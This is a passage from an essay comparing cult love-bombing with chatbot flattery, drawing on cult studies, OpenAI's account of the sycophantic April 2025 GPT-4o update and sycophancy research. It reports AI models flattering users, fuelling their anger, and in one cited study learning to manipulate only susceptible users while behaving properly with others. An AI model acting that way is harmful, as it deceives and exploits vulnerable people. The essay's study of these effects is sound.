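Suppose a chatbot never threatens its users or withholds affection. On Stein's theory, a frightened user who turns to it should calm down, because the chatbot is not what frightened her. She therefore has no reason to keep seeking a comfort that never comes. On Dutton and Painter's theory, the chatbot's kindness is pleasant, but the chatbot has caused no suffering for that kindness to relieve. It also has no power to punish her for leaving.

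On this view, a chatbot's flattery produces only fondness and habit. The user may enjoy the chatbot's company and open the app every evening, but if it became rude or cold, she would use it less or switch to a competitor. She would not stay attached to it for months, as the women in Dutton and Painter's study did to partners who had treated them badly. This prediction could turn out to be false, which is the main reason the view is more than an argument about words.

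However, the prediction rules out only attachment that depends on fear. Bowlby held that the strength of a bond is unrelated to its quality, so a kind figure can also inspire a strong bond. Most children are attached to parents who comfort them reliably. Under these theories, a user such as Lonnie DiNello could become attached to her AI companions in the same way.

The hypothetical chatbot may also be too simple. Bowlby thought that threats of any kind lead people to seek out an attachment figure, and many users already face a threat when they turn to a chatbot, such as a break-up or the loss of a job. If the chatbot agrees with a user that his family is against him, it can add to his fear and weaken the other relationships where he might find comfort, while remaining affectionate throughout. The Shamblin complaint describes something close to this. ChatGPT did not threaten Shamblin, so the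 case does not fully fit Stein's theory, but if the allegations are true, it did involve the isolation she considers essential.

### Why people come and why they stay

People who hold the first view can reasonably reply that Stein, Dutton and Painter explain why people stay in a harmful group or relationship, while love-bombing, as Singer defined it, is meant to explain why they join. Cult recruits and chatbot users might go through the same thing in their first week, even if cults and chatbots differ completely by the sixth month.

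Stein's own work supports the reply. Her book covers recruitment and indoctrination in separate chapters, and her statement to the congressional committee places the bond "beyond the initial recruitment phase". The women in Henderson's sample had been with their partners for more than a decade on average, so their attachment after leaving is little evidence of how they felt in the first month. Lesiak argues that the bond forms earlier in the relationship, before the physical violence starts. But by her account verbal cruelty had usually started months before the violence, so affection alone did not produce even this bond.

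Galanti's weekend is better evidence for the reply. She grew fond of Jane and Susan in less than three days, and nobody frightened her or withdrew their affection, so her fondness cannot have been a traumatic bond.

This is mostly compatible with the second view. The members' kindness gave Galanti a reason to like them, but a person can like two people and still be able to leave them. In Stein's theory, the early affection still matters because a frightened member is unlikely to turn for comfort to people who have never been kind to her. Love-bombing would then be the first step towards a bond that only the later steps complete. Chatbot flattery might reproduce that first step exactly without ever producing the bond.

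But many chatbot users do stay, some for years, and the second view can explain this fairly easily. Theories such as traumatic bonding exist to explain why anyone stays with a person who hurts them, and no such theory is needed to explain why people keep using something pleasant, cheap and always available. The harder cases are users who stay although the chatbot is clearly harming them. If there are many of these, and the chatbot was never cold or threatening to them, they are a serious problem for the second view.

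### Evidence that would decide between them

The most useful evidence would come from measuring attachment in new recruits and new chatbot users during the first few weeks, before either had met any threat or coldness, using the same three signs for both. If both were already attached, and those who had received more praise were more attached, the reply would be correct that the early stages match. If both merely liked the cult or chatbot, and the recruits became attached only after the cult began to frighten them, Stein would be right about where the bond comes from.

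Such a study of cults would be difficult because few groups would let researchers in. Former guests are easier to find. Many people must have been treated warmly for a weekend at a camp like Galanti's and then gone home, and researchers could ask whether they missed their hosts or had forgotten them within a month. Their memories would be less reliable than measurements made at the time, but they would at least help correct the bias that comes from studying only those who stayed.

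Researchers could test the second view by randomly assigning volunteers to a chatbot that is always warm or to one that is warm on some days and curt on others, then ending access after a few weeks and measuring how much the volunteers miss it. The view predicts that people will miss the erratic chatbot more. If they tire of it and miss the steady one more, then withdrawal is not what creates the bond, at least at the mild levels an ethics committee would permit.

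Researchers could also do a follow-up like the six-month one in Dutton and Painter's study of women who had left violent men, this time measuring how quickly people who have given up a chatbot stop longing for it. If the longing was only fondness and habit, it should fade much faster than the women's attachment did. A slower decline would be hard to explain on the second view, unless the chatbot had been less consistent than its users thought.

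## The view that affection explains less than is supposed

Most of the evidence for the other two views comes from people who became attached, such as former cult members, women who had left violent men, and chatbot users whose families went to court. People who hold the third view point to those who received the same affection and did not become attached. In the late 1970s, a psychiatrist and a sociologist separately counted how many guests at Unification Church workshops joined the church. The great majority went home after the same weekend of warmth and attention as the few who stayed. On the third view, something other than affection must explain the difference.

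### Galanter's workshops

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied guests at a sequence of workshops lasting 21 days. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he reports that 71% dropped out after the opening two-day workshop. Most of the rest left later, and 9% eventually joined the church. Langone (1993), in *Research on Destructive Cults*, quotes a critic of Galanter's who gives the number of joiners as nine, so the study must have begun with about 100 guests.

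Galanter tested the guests at several points, which let him compare those who stayed with those who left. The guests who continued after the first weekend felt closer to the group than the early dropouts and accepted more of its creed. This fits the idea that affection persuades newcomers to stay a little longer. But the nine who joined and the 20 or so who left later felt equally close to the church and believed in it equally. The joiners differed in having weaker personal ties outside it.

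Suppose two guests reach the third week equally fond of their hosts, who have been equally kind to both. One has a girlfriend and a circle of friends outside the group, and the other has recently moved to the city and knows almost nobody. According to Galanter's findings, the newcomer is more likely to join. Unless the workshops weakened his outside ties, the difference comes from his life before he arrived.

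Galanter found no sign that the joiners felt closer to the group than the later dropouts did, as they should have if affection meant more to people who get little of it elsewhere. But with only nine joiners, he could have missed all but a large difference, so his finding that closeness did not matter at this stage is tentative.

### Barker's thousand guests

Eileen Barker's study was much larger. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that it took about two years before she could study the movement on her own terms. Those terms included funding from a British research council and a complete list of the church's British members, from which she randomly chose people to interview. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a catalogue of British statistics on religion, lists her samples as 224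 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

Barker wanted to test the claim that the church's methods were irresistible. According to her *In God's Name*, the church had near-complete control of its guests' surroundings during a weekend workshop. Guests had few chances to talk among themselves without a member present, and members often accompanied them even to the bathroom. This is an example of encapsulation, keeping a prospective member among the group's people and ideas and away from outside contacts. Yet 90% of the more than 1,000 people she studied did not join, so the surroundings alone cannot have decided the outcome.

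Accounts of Barker's figures for 1979 agree fairly well on the 90%, and on the roughly 4% who were members two years later, but they disagree about how many joined briefly. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book, Sexton (1984) says that 10% joined for more than a week. Later summaries give 8%, or "fewer than 25%". Sexton's figure fits best with Barker's own statement that 90% did not join. Some writers also say that the 90% had "no further involvement", which is a stronger claim than Barker's because a guest could go on to a longer workshop, as Galanter's later dropouts did, and still never join.

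By Sexton's percentages, out of 1,000 guests, 100 joined for more than a week and 40 were full-time members two years later. The church therefore lost most of its guests and most of its recruits, who generally left without a deprogrammer's help. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, concludes that mind control could hardly explain membership adequately.

*The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) argues that people often overlook the appeal of the church's teaching. The teaching presents history as God's long effort to restore a lost ideal, and it promised young idealists a part in completing that work. A guest who found this convincing had a reason to join whether or not anyone praised him. Barker met a few members who had joined after reading the church's scripture, the *Divine Principle*, without ever attending a workshop.

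Barker compared joiners with people of similar age and background and did not find them weak or highly suggestible. They were disproportionately white and middle class, wanted to improve the world and were often looking for a religious answer to its problems. Many came from happy families. But according to Sexton, joiners tended to have had a dip in happiness and confidence later than most people do. When asked about their ideals when they met the church, they were especially likely to say they had wanted "something" but did not know what.

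Galanter and his colleagues found something similar in an earlier survey of 237 members, *The "Moonies"* (1979). Members reported having been significantly more distressed before their conversion than after it. These reports depend on memory, and converts have a reason to remember their old lives as unhappy. Still, the reports suggest that many members were dissatisfied before recruiters began praising them.

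### Whether the members meant it

Barker received some of the compliments herself. Sexton quotes her as saying that in Liverpool she was "uniquely" told that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The rose was plainly part of a routine. Sexton, not Barker, calls such affection "bogus".

The members Barker describes believed they were helping to bring the Kingdom of Heaven to earth. They could also measure their success by the money they raised and the number of people they brought to a centre. A member might therefore like a guest, sincerely want to save her and also want to add her to the total. Barker's evidence makes it hard to believe that all the affection was pretence, but it does not show that the members wanted nothing in return. Some also withheld information. Sexton reports that 18% of American members did not realise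 they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined.

Barker also describes a woman she calls Amy, who formed a strong bond with a man who showed her no affection. In her early twenties, Amy joined a different movement through its yoga classes, and she later went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. The group had seemed loving at first, but she found it hard to make close friends there, and leaders separated members who grew too attached to each other. She still came to see the group's guru as a parent and believed he spoke to her in dreams, although he paid her no attention and almost certainly did not know she existed.

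"I'd have followed anyone who gave me attention," Amy told Barker, but she had imagined the guru's attention. One case cannot show how common this is, and her group had also isolated and frightened her, which Stein's theory requires. But her case does show that people can be attached to someone who did not supply the affection. The same may be true of some chatbot users, who supply much of the relationship themselves.

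### Whether 4% is a small share

Defenders of the mind-control theory draw the opposite conclusion from Barker's figures. They find it remarkable that nearly 4% of people who came for a weekend were still in the church two years later, having given up careers or studies to raise money and recruit on the streets. They say that only about 1% of people who attended the evangelist Billy Graham's crusades came forward at his invitation, and that those who did went back to their ordinary jobs and families.

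This comparison depends on who is counted. Anyone could attend one of Graham's crusades, whereas Barker's guests had already shown enough interest to give up a weekend. Of everyone who visited a Unification Church centre at least once, fewer than 0.5% were still in the movement two years later, which is less than half the rate for Graham's audiences. But the church asked for far more than Graham did, so even this lower rate might be impressive. Neither comparison shows how much of the result was due to affection.

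Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, makes a broader case against theories of manipulation by affection. He points out that the original research on prison camps in China and Korea found that even physical force did little more than make people comply briefly. It would be odd if friendliness could lastingly change people's beliefs when captivity could not. If the techniques were that powerful, the groups should also have grown much larger. Richardson estimates that the Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members and had fallen to 2,000 or 3,000 by the time he wrote. Another movement, The Family, attracted more than 57,000 people over 25 years but had only about 3,000 adult members at the end of that period.

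Richardson's comparison with prison camps is weaker than it looks, because prisoners know their guards are enemies and resist them, while guests have less reason to resist people who seem to like them. Richardson's figures on size and turnover are harder to answer, and they are strong evidence against any theory that love-bombing reliably captures people.

Richardson also argues that the theory of brainwashing suits the people who promote it. Parents can blame the group for their children's choices, and former members can blame it for decisions they now regret. Deprogrammers can use the theory to justify their work, and the people they deprogram often adopt it from them. This is a reason to treat former members' stories with caution, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. In Richardson's own account, many recruits actively seek out new groups, try their way of life and leave when it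 no longer suits them.

Langone, a psychologist and critic of cults, replies that scholars like Richardson attack a caricature. He says he and his colleagues never claimed that cults turn people into automata and have long accepted that the recruit's own state matters. He also questions research that relies on a group's cooperation. In one of Galanter's studies, every member at a meeting organised by the church took part, whereas other researchers sent 100 questionnaires to members of cultic groups and received no replies. Members may want to make their group look good, which is a serious problem for surveys of how they feel but less so for a count of who went home. Barker admitted in 1995 that several scholars had responded to the one-sidedness of cult critics with unbalanced selections of their own.

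Langone's reply points to a flaw in the argument from numbers. Most heavy smokers never get lung cancer, yet smoking causes most cases of it. In the same way, affection could be the reason that many of Barker's 40 stayed, even though it failed with the other 960. To find out, Barker would have needed a second group of guests who heard the same lectures from merely polite hosts. Affection would have made no difference if 4% of those guests had also become lasting members, but would have quadrupled the share who did if only 1% had. Neither Barker nor Galanter had such a comparison group.

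The figures also measure joining rather than attachment. Galanti, who grew fond of two members in a weekend and then went home, would be among the 90% who did not join. Galanter's later dropouts felt as close to the group as the joiners did. The third view's claim that affection alone seldom makes people join a cult is therefore well supported, but the claim that affection does little to create attachment has much less support.

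### How many chatbot users are attached

Counting everyone is also useful with chatbots, because lawsuits and support groups show only the worst cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looked for conversations that suggested an exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition is narrower than attachment in general, since a person can be attached to a chatbot without neglecting anyone.

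A share of 0.15% is only about one user in 670, but OpenAI said in the same month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people. The Unification Church kept a much larger share of its workshop guests, but Barker thinks its Western membership probably never exceeded a few thousand in the late 1970s and 1980s. Attachment to ChatGPT can therefore be rare among its users and still affect hundreds of times as many people as the Church had Western members.

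The total over a year could be larger still, because the estimate covers a single week. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of attachment every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If new people replaced a tenth of them each week, the total after 52 weeks would be about 7.3 million. OpenAI's estimate does not show which is closer to the truth.

Barker's 4% and OpenAI's 0.15% describe different populations and outcomes, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that a workshop is about 27 times as good as a chatbot at creating attachment. Barker's guests had chosen to spend two days with a religious group, while OpenAI's total includes people who only asked for a recipe. A fairer comparison might use people who talk to ChatGPT about their lives every day, whose rate would presumably be higher. As for outcomes, Barker counted people who were still full-time members after two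 years, whatever they felt about anyone in the group. OpenAI looked for signs of feeling in a week's messages, whether or not the user had sacrificed anything for the chatbot.

OpenAI's estimate is also much less certain than a count of members. The company warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how it measures them can affect the results considerably. If it wrongly identified one ordinary user in 1,000 as attached, those errors would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. But it would miss anyone who was deeply attached and never showed it in a message. OpenAI also has an interest in a low figure, and outsiders cannot easily check its work.

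### Which users became dependent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that gives a better idea of who is affected. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it.

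Neither the more expressive voice nor the personal conversations made people more dependent on average. The clearest difference was that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable by the end, whichever version they had. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it.

These results resemble Galanter's in one respect. Participants received much the same treatment, and what they brought to it seemed to matter more than the differences between versions. This gives some support to the third view. But the researchers did not control how much each person used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may have made people dependent, or people becoming dependent may have used it more. Lonely people may also have been more inclined to keep talking, although heavy use might itself weaken ties to other people.

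The trial also provides little evidence about users such as Micky Small, who spent ten or more hours a day with ChatGPT, because participants had to use the chatbot for only five minutes. Nor does a more expressive voice necessarily give more praise. Everyone in the trial talked to a version of ChatGPT, and nobody was randomly assigned to one that flattered them less. If ChatGPT's ordinary level of praise was enough to make some people dependent, comparing the voices would not have revealed it.

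## Whether it matters that the chatbot has no plan

On the second view, love-bombing creates attachment through a recruiter's purpose and a later withdrawal of affection, and chatbot flattery involves neither. The claim about purpose could be wrong in two ways. Chatbot flattery may be more purposeful than it looks, or its lack of purpose may make no difference to the person who receives it.

Whether a chatbot's flattery has an aim depends on how and why companies train it. Psychology researchers have used computers since the 1990s to study whether the people being flattered care if there is one.

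### How training produces praise that nobody asked for

Companies build a chatbot in stages, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. They start with a base model, which has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. They then train it on good answers that people or other models have written. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and the company's system scores them. The company then adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

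That last signal can reward flattery. Suppose raters compare two replies to a user's poem, one praising it as beautiful and the other describing it as promising but slow in the second verse. Nobody has told the raters to reward compliments, and most of them would probably say they value honesty, but slightly more of them choose the first reply because it is nicer to read. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace this to ordinary human biases. People prefer information that supports what they already believe, and they tend to reason their way to comforting conclusions. A chatbot may therefore learn to validate users because validation pleases raters in the short term, whether or not it helps users.

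Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose 55 raters in 100 choose the warmer answer. The trained model will not simply give the warmer answer 55% of the time. In the standard mathematics of the method, which real training only approximates, the result is:

new odds of the warmer answer = original odds × (55/45)^k

The power k is larger when the company lets the model move further from its starting point. If the model was originally equally likely to give either answer and k is 10, the new odds are about 7.4 to 1 in favor of the warmer answer. The model then gives that answer 88% of the time, even though only a bare majority of raters preferred it.

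Dohnány and colleagues call this a proxy failure. The company wants a chatbot that is good for people in the long run, but it has to train the model on something easier to measure, such as ratings. Universities have the same problem when they judge scholars by how often others cite them. Other well-meant goals can produce sycophancy. In one study that Dohnány and colleagues describe, training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and endorse users' false beliefs.

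### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI says it did not intend this behaviour.

The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user and an added reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If that is right, the tendency to flatter was already there, and the update weakened a restraint on it.

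OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the standard evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one by giving it to a small number of users, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

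On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

It is less clear how much weight OpenAI gave to whether people came back. It says its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and "usage patterns". Usage patterns could include return visits, but the company does not say whether they did in this case. This matters because a company that releases whichever version people return to most will select for flattery if flattery brings them back, even if nobody proposed it.

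OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and it would be more comfortable calling the flattery an accident than a strategy. But it admitted some embarrassing details, such as overruling its testers. It also withdrew the update within days, which would be strange if it had planned the flattery to win users.

### Whether current models still flatter

The problem extended beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy was widespread among the 11 models it studied, which included GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and some made by DeepSeek. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The study came out in March 2026, when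 GPT-4o was almost two years old, so it may not describe the latest models well.

Anthropic has published more recent figures for its own models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that the company scored Claude Opus 5.5 and its predecessor, Opus 5, for "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition" on an automated scale from 1 to 10, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. Over roughly 4,000 investigations of each model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77.

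These averages are close to the bottom of the scale, but they can hide bad cases. A mean of 1.60 could come from slight sycophancy in most investigations, or from none in 14 out of 15 and the worst possible score in the remaining one. The second case would be much worse for a vulnerable user. Anthropic also designed the audit and ran it on its own products.

Other researchers are developing tests for behaviour that a general average can miss. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy when a user keeps up the pressure over many turns, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measures excessive praise. Long conversations are especially important for attachment. Dohnány and colleagues point out that companies often test chatbots in short, simulated conversations before release, whereas real ones can go on for days. A chatbot that is restrained at first may become less so over a long conversation.

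### A plan, a tendency and a commercial aim

Critics often describe sycophancy as if it were a strategy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, says that sycophantic models "single-mindedly" pursue human approval and may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". This language could refer to a plan in the model, a tendency produced by training, or the company's aims, and the evidence for each is different.

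A model would have a plan if it had a goal, such as keeping a user talking, and chose its compliments to achieve that goal. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update does not require such a plan. The model flattered people because its training had made flattering answers more likely.

However, training can produce behavior that looks very much like a plan. Before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easier to manipulate than others. The models learned to manipulate the susceptible users and behave properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of the users were susceptible. Nobody had told the models to look for such users. Training reinforced whatever earned approval, and manipulation earned it only from some users.

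A recruiter who picks out a lonely traveller at a bus station does much the same thing deliberately. Du and colleagues argue that chatbots lack this skill because their sycophancy comes from statistical tendencies that apply to all users and topics. The experiment suggests that a chatbot can acquire it if different kinds of people give it different feedback during training. But the users were simulated and the models are now old, so the experiment is a reason to be wary of that training method, not evidence that ChatGPT singles out lonely people.

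Even if the chatbot has no plan, the company that makes it has aims. Fogg (1998) argued in *Persuasive Computers* that computers can inherit intentions from the people who make them, those who pass them on to others, or those who use them to change themselves. A woman who asks ChatGPT to boost her confidence before an interview has supplied the purpose herself. If the chatbot praises her when she only wanted help with a spreadsheet, any purpose behind the praise must come from the company.

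OpenAI wants people to use ChatGPT, and flattery may encourage them to, but the company could benefit from flattery without having planned it. An article in Communications of the ACM contrasts deliberate persuaders, such as cult leaders, with technologies that change people's lives by accident. Cars helped create the American suburbs, though nobody invented them to persuade people to commute. Flattery by a general-purpose assistant may have begun as a similar accident.

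Companies can measure sycophancy and train against it, so a company that knows its chatbot flatters users and leaves the flattery in place has made a choice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* warns that developers may have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer sycophantic models. A company can therefore keep flattery for commercial reasons even if nobody planned it.

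The case for a deliberate plan is stronger with companion chatbots, because their makers sell affection. The complaint about Replika alleges that its design encourages emotional dependence, and some companion apps respond to a user's goodbye by pressing them to stay. So it is fair to say that much of ChatGPT's flattery arose without a plan, but it is less certain that any remaining flattery is unplanned, and the flattery of some companion apps may be deliberate.

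### Praise that people know is empty

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether people ignore praise they know is empty. In the study, 41 people each worked with a computer on a cooperative task. One group received what the researchers called sincere praise from the computer, another received flattery that they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third received generic feedback.

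People who received flattery were in a better mood than those who received generic feedback. They also thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded similarly to people who received sincere praise.

The similarity between the effects of flattery and sincere praise is less certain than the benefit of flattery over generic feedback. If the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 14 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between the two kinds of praise, of about one standard deviation. Flattery might have pleased people noticeably less than sincere praise without the researchers being able to tell.

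A later experiment, reported in *Sincere praise and flattery*, did find such a difference. Participants received praise from the face of an animated character. Sincere praise made them happier than flattery did and made them like the character more, though flattery still did better than the control condition on both measures. The more strongly participants tended to seek praise, the smaller the difference in how much they liked the sincere and the flattering character (a correlation of −0.42).

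Attempts to repeat the result with computers have had mixed success. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* describes one study in which flattery from a computer worked only on people with a lot of computer experience, and another in which it improved people's impressions of the computer more generally. The first study's finding is surprising if flattery works by making people forget they are dealing with a machine, since experienced users should be the least likely to forget.

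These experiments also don't compare praise that somebody means with praise that nobody means. *Silicon sycophants* compared praise that seemed to reflect people's work with praise that did not, but all of it came from a computer that had no feelings about anyone. Fogg and Nass compared their results with earlier research and concluded that computer flattery has the same general effects as human flattery. To test whether it matters that somebody means the praise, researchers could give everyone the same compliments and tell half the participants that a person wrote them.

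### Flattery with an obvious motive

A newcomer who notices that a recruiter has a motive for praising them has a reason to discount the praise. Galanti noticed the motive at Camp K and was moved anyway. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied why this might happen, using a leaflet in which a new department store complimented readers on their fashion sense. The leaflet was impersonal, and according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised that the store was flattering them to sell clothes.

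In one of the experiments that HKUST (2010) describes, some participants had only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others could take as long as they wanted. Those who had to answer quickly gave much more favourable ratings, even of the store's sincerity. Chan and Sengupta take this to mean that flattery immediately produces a good feeling towards the flatterer, and that people then correct for the motive if they have time to think.

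Another experiment tested whether the good feeling affects what people do. Participants saw the flattering leaflet and one from a store that did not flatter them, then chose a coupon for one of the two stores. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. If the stores were otherwise equally attractive, about half would have chosen each coupon without flattery, so the flattery made almost no difference at first and a large one after three days. People's objection to the motive seems to have faded faster than their pleasure in the compliment.

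In a third experiment, participants read about the store's drawbacks, such as high prices. Their considered opinion of the store fell, but their immediate feeling towards it stayed just as favourable. This could help explain why someone can list a group's faults and still feel warmly towards its members.

The effect also depended on how people felt about themselves beforehand. Flattery had less effect on people who had just written about a trait they valued in themselves, and more on people who had written about something they wanted to change. This fits Barker's finding that people who joined the Unification Church had often been through a period of lower confidence. The same may be true of people who turn to a chatbot after a break-up. But a few minutes of writing is a mild intervention, and people are unlikely to become attached to a shop, so the experiment only suggests that people with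 low confidence respond more to praise.

These results cast doubt on the claim that flattery needs a purpose to work. In the coupon experiment, the obvious motive gave people a reason to resist the flattery, at least for a while. Someone who believes that a chatbot wants nothing from her may not resist even briefly, so its lack of a plan could make its praise more effective than a recruiter's.

But people can distrust a chatbot's praise for other reasons. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study in which participants discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. They became more sceptical when the chatbot both changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them. It seemed to be trying too hard to please, like John at Camp K, who kept telling Galanti how alike they were. This scepticism would protect people from crude flattery,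 but perhaps not from a chatbot that agrees with them more subtly.

### Why targets believe what onlookers doubt

The Dutch psychologist Roos Vonk studied why people often accept flattery that seems obviously insincere to everyone else. ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees* reports that students in her experiments, published in 2002, generally liked people who complimented them, whether or not they thought the compliments were true. Vonk explained that flattery feels good even to someone who knows it may not be entirely accurate.

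In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk writes that observers tend to notice quickly when one person is trying to win another's favour, while the target is less suspicious. The target wants to think well of herself, so she has little reason to question someone who agrees with her. An observer gains nothing from believing the compliment and may even find it irritating.

Vonk's distinction may help explain why OpenAI's tests gave a misleading picture of the GPT-4o update. The users in the A/B test were the targets of the flattery, and they liked it. The expert testers were closer to onlookers because their job was to judge the model, and some thought something was wrong. This is a guess about one episode, but it suggests that companies should be wary of asking only the people being flattered whether a chatbot flatters too much.

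Chatbots praise people in private, and love-bombers all join in the praise, so in neither case is there a sceptical onlooker. The target has to doubt the praise herself, and she is the person least inclined to do so. Dohnány and colleagues say that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

Vonk defines ingratiation by its motive, which is to make the other person like you. Helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if you want to borrow his car and ordinary kindness if you don't. But the friend gets the same help either way, and if he never suspects a motive, it cannot affect how he feels about the help.

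Vonk also thinks that much ingratiation is unconscious. The flatterer may believe that he and the target simply get along well, and neither has much reason to question this. The contrast between a scheming recruiter and a chatbot with no plan is therefore too sharp. Many of the members Barker met believed they were helping their guests, and may have flattered them without thinking of it as a technique.

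All these experiments measured mood, opinions or a choice between coupons, within minutes or at most a few days. They are good evidence that praise can make people like its source even when it has no purpose, but none of them measured attachment.

### What a purpose still adds

A recruiter's purpose matters less for how the praise feels than for who receives it and what happens if they pull away. The Unification Church's recruiters could approach a young traveller with a backpack and ignore a couple hurrying to a restaurant, while a general-purpose chatbot responds to whoever opens it. The two may still reach similar people if lonely people use chatbots more. But a user who finds the chatbot tiresome can stay away, whereas the group may phone a recruit who tries to do so.

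A purpose also lets people prepare and time their affection. Fradera (2016) describes a study of company directors in which those who planned to win over another director first thought about him in a way that made them like him more. This made their flattery more convincing when they met. Galanti's hosts also prepared, by arranging the dance that they later praised. A chatbot doesn't need to save its warmest compliments for a particular moment, such as the evening before a guest must decide whether to stay.

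Most importantly, a recruiter asks for something in return. People tend to return favours even to machines. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that participants gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different computer. They also worked longer, did better work and felt happier. So kindness from a machine can make people more willing to do something for it, but somebody has to decide what to ask for.

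The Unification Church had a series of requests ready for its dinner guests, from a weekend at a camp to a life of fundraising. ChatGPT might give a user just as many compliments, but it would have no seminar to offer her afterward. A companion app, however, might offer her a premium subscription.

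## Whether attachment needs withdrawal

People who hold the second view also claim that affection binds people only if somebody later takes it away or gives it unpredictably. They often mention slot machines, which keep people playing for hours by paying out now and then, and they think a partner or leader who is kind now and then holds people in the same way. If they are right, a chatbot that praises every message should create little attachment, because its users never have to wonder whether the praise will come.

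### What intermittent reward does

The slot-machine comparison comes from learning theory, which studies how reward and punishment change behaviour. Intermittent reinforcement means rewarding an act only some of the time. Its best-known effect is that the behaviour lasts longer after the rewards stop. A pigeon that got grain for only some pecks keeps pecking much longer than one that got grain for every peck.

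One explanation is that the second pigeon takes longer to discover that anything has changed. Imagine a chatbot that praises a user after every message. The first message that gets no praise tells her that something is different. Another chatbot praises one message in four, at random. Each message then has a 75% chance of getting no praise, so the chance that ten in a row get none is:

0.75^10 ≈ 0.056, or 5.6%

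Someone who sends this chatbot a hundred messages will probably see a run of ten like that, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The probability of a run doesn't fall to 1% until it reaches about 16 messages. This user therefore has good reason to keep trying long after the first user has drawn her conclusion.

But how long someone persists after a reward ends doesn't show how attached they were while it continued. The first user might stop writing within a day but miss the chatbot for months, while the second might keep writing for two weeks, then give up and never think of it again. The second user's persistence looks a little like seeking closeness, which is a sign of attachment, but she may only be checking whether the praise still comes. It doesn't show that she turns to the chatbot for comfort or would be distressed to lose it.

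According to learning theory, rewarding an act every time is usually the quickest way to establish a habit. A chatbot that always praises could therefore get people into the habit of using it sooner than one that praises unpredictably, though the habit should also fade sooner if the praise stopped.

Unpredictable praise is also much milder than the abuse that Dutton and Painter studied. If a chatbot ignores three of a user's good ideas and praises the fourth, the user misses some pleasure but does not suffer, so the praise brings no relief.

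### Praise that follows criticism

In the 1960s, social psychologists studied the related question of whether people are more attracted to someone who grows to like them than to someone who has liked them from the beginning (Finkel and Baumeister, 2010, *Attraction and Rejection*). Aronson and Linder tested this in 1965 by varying how an evaluator's opinion of the participants changed. According to *Top 5 Classic Studies in the Psychology of Attraction*, a teaching summary, participants liked an evaluator who was positive throughout, but they preferred one who began negative and became positive.

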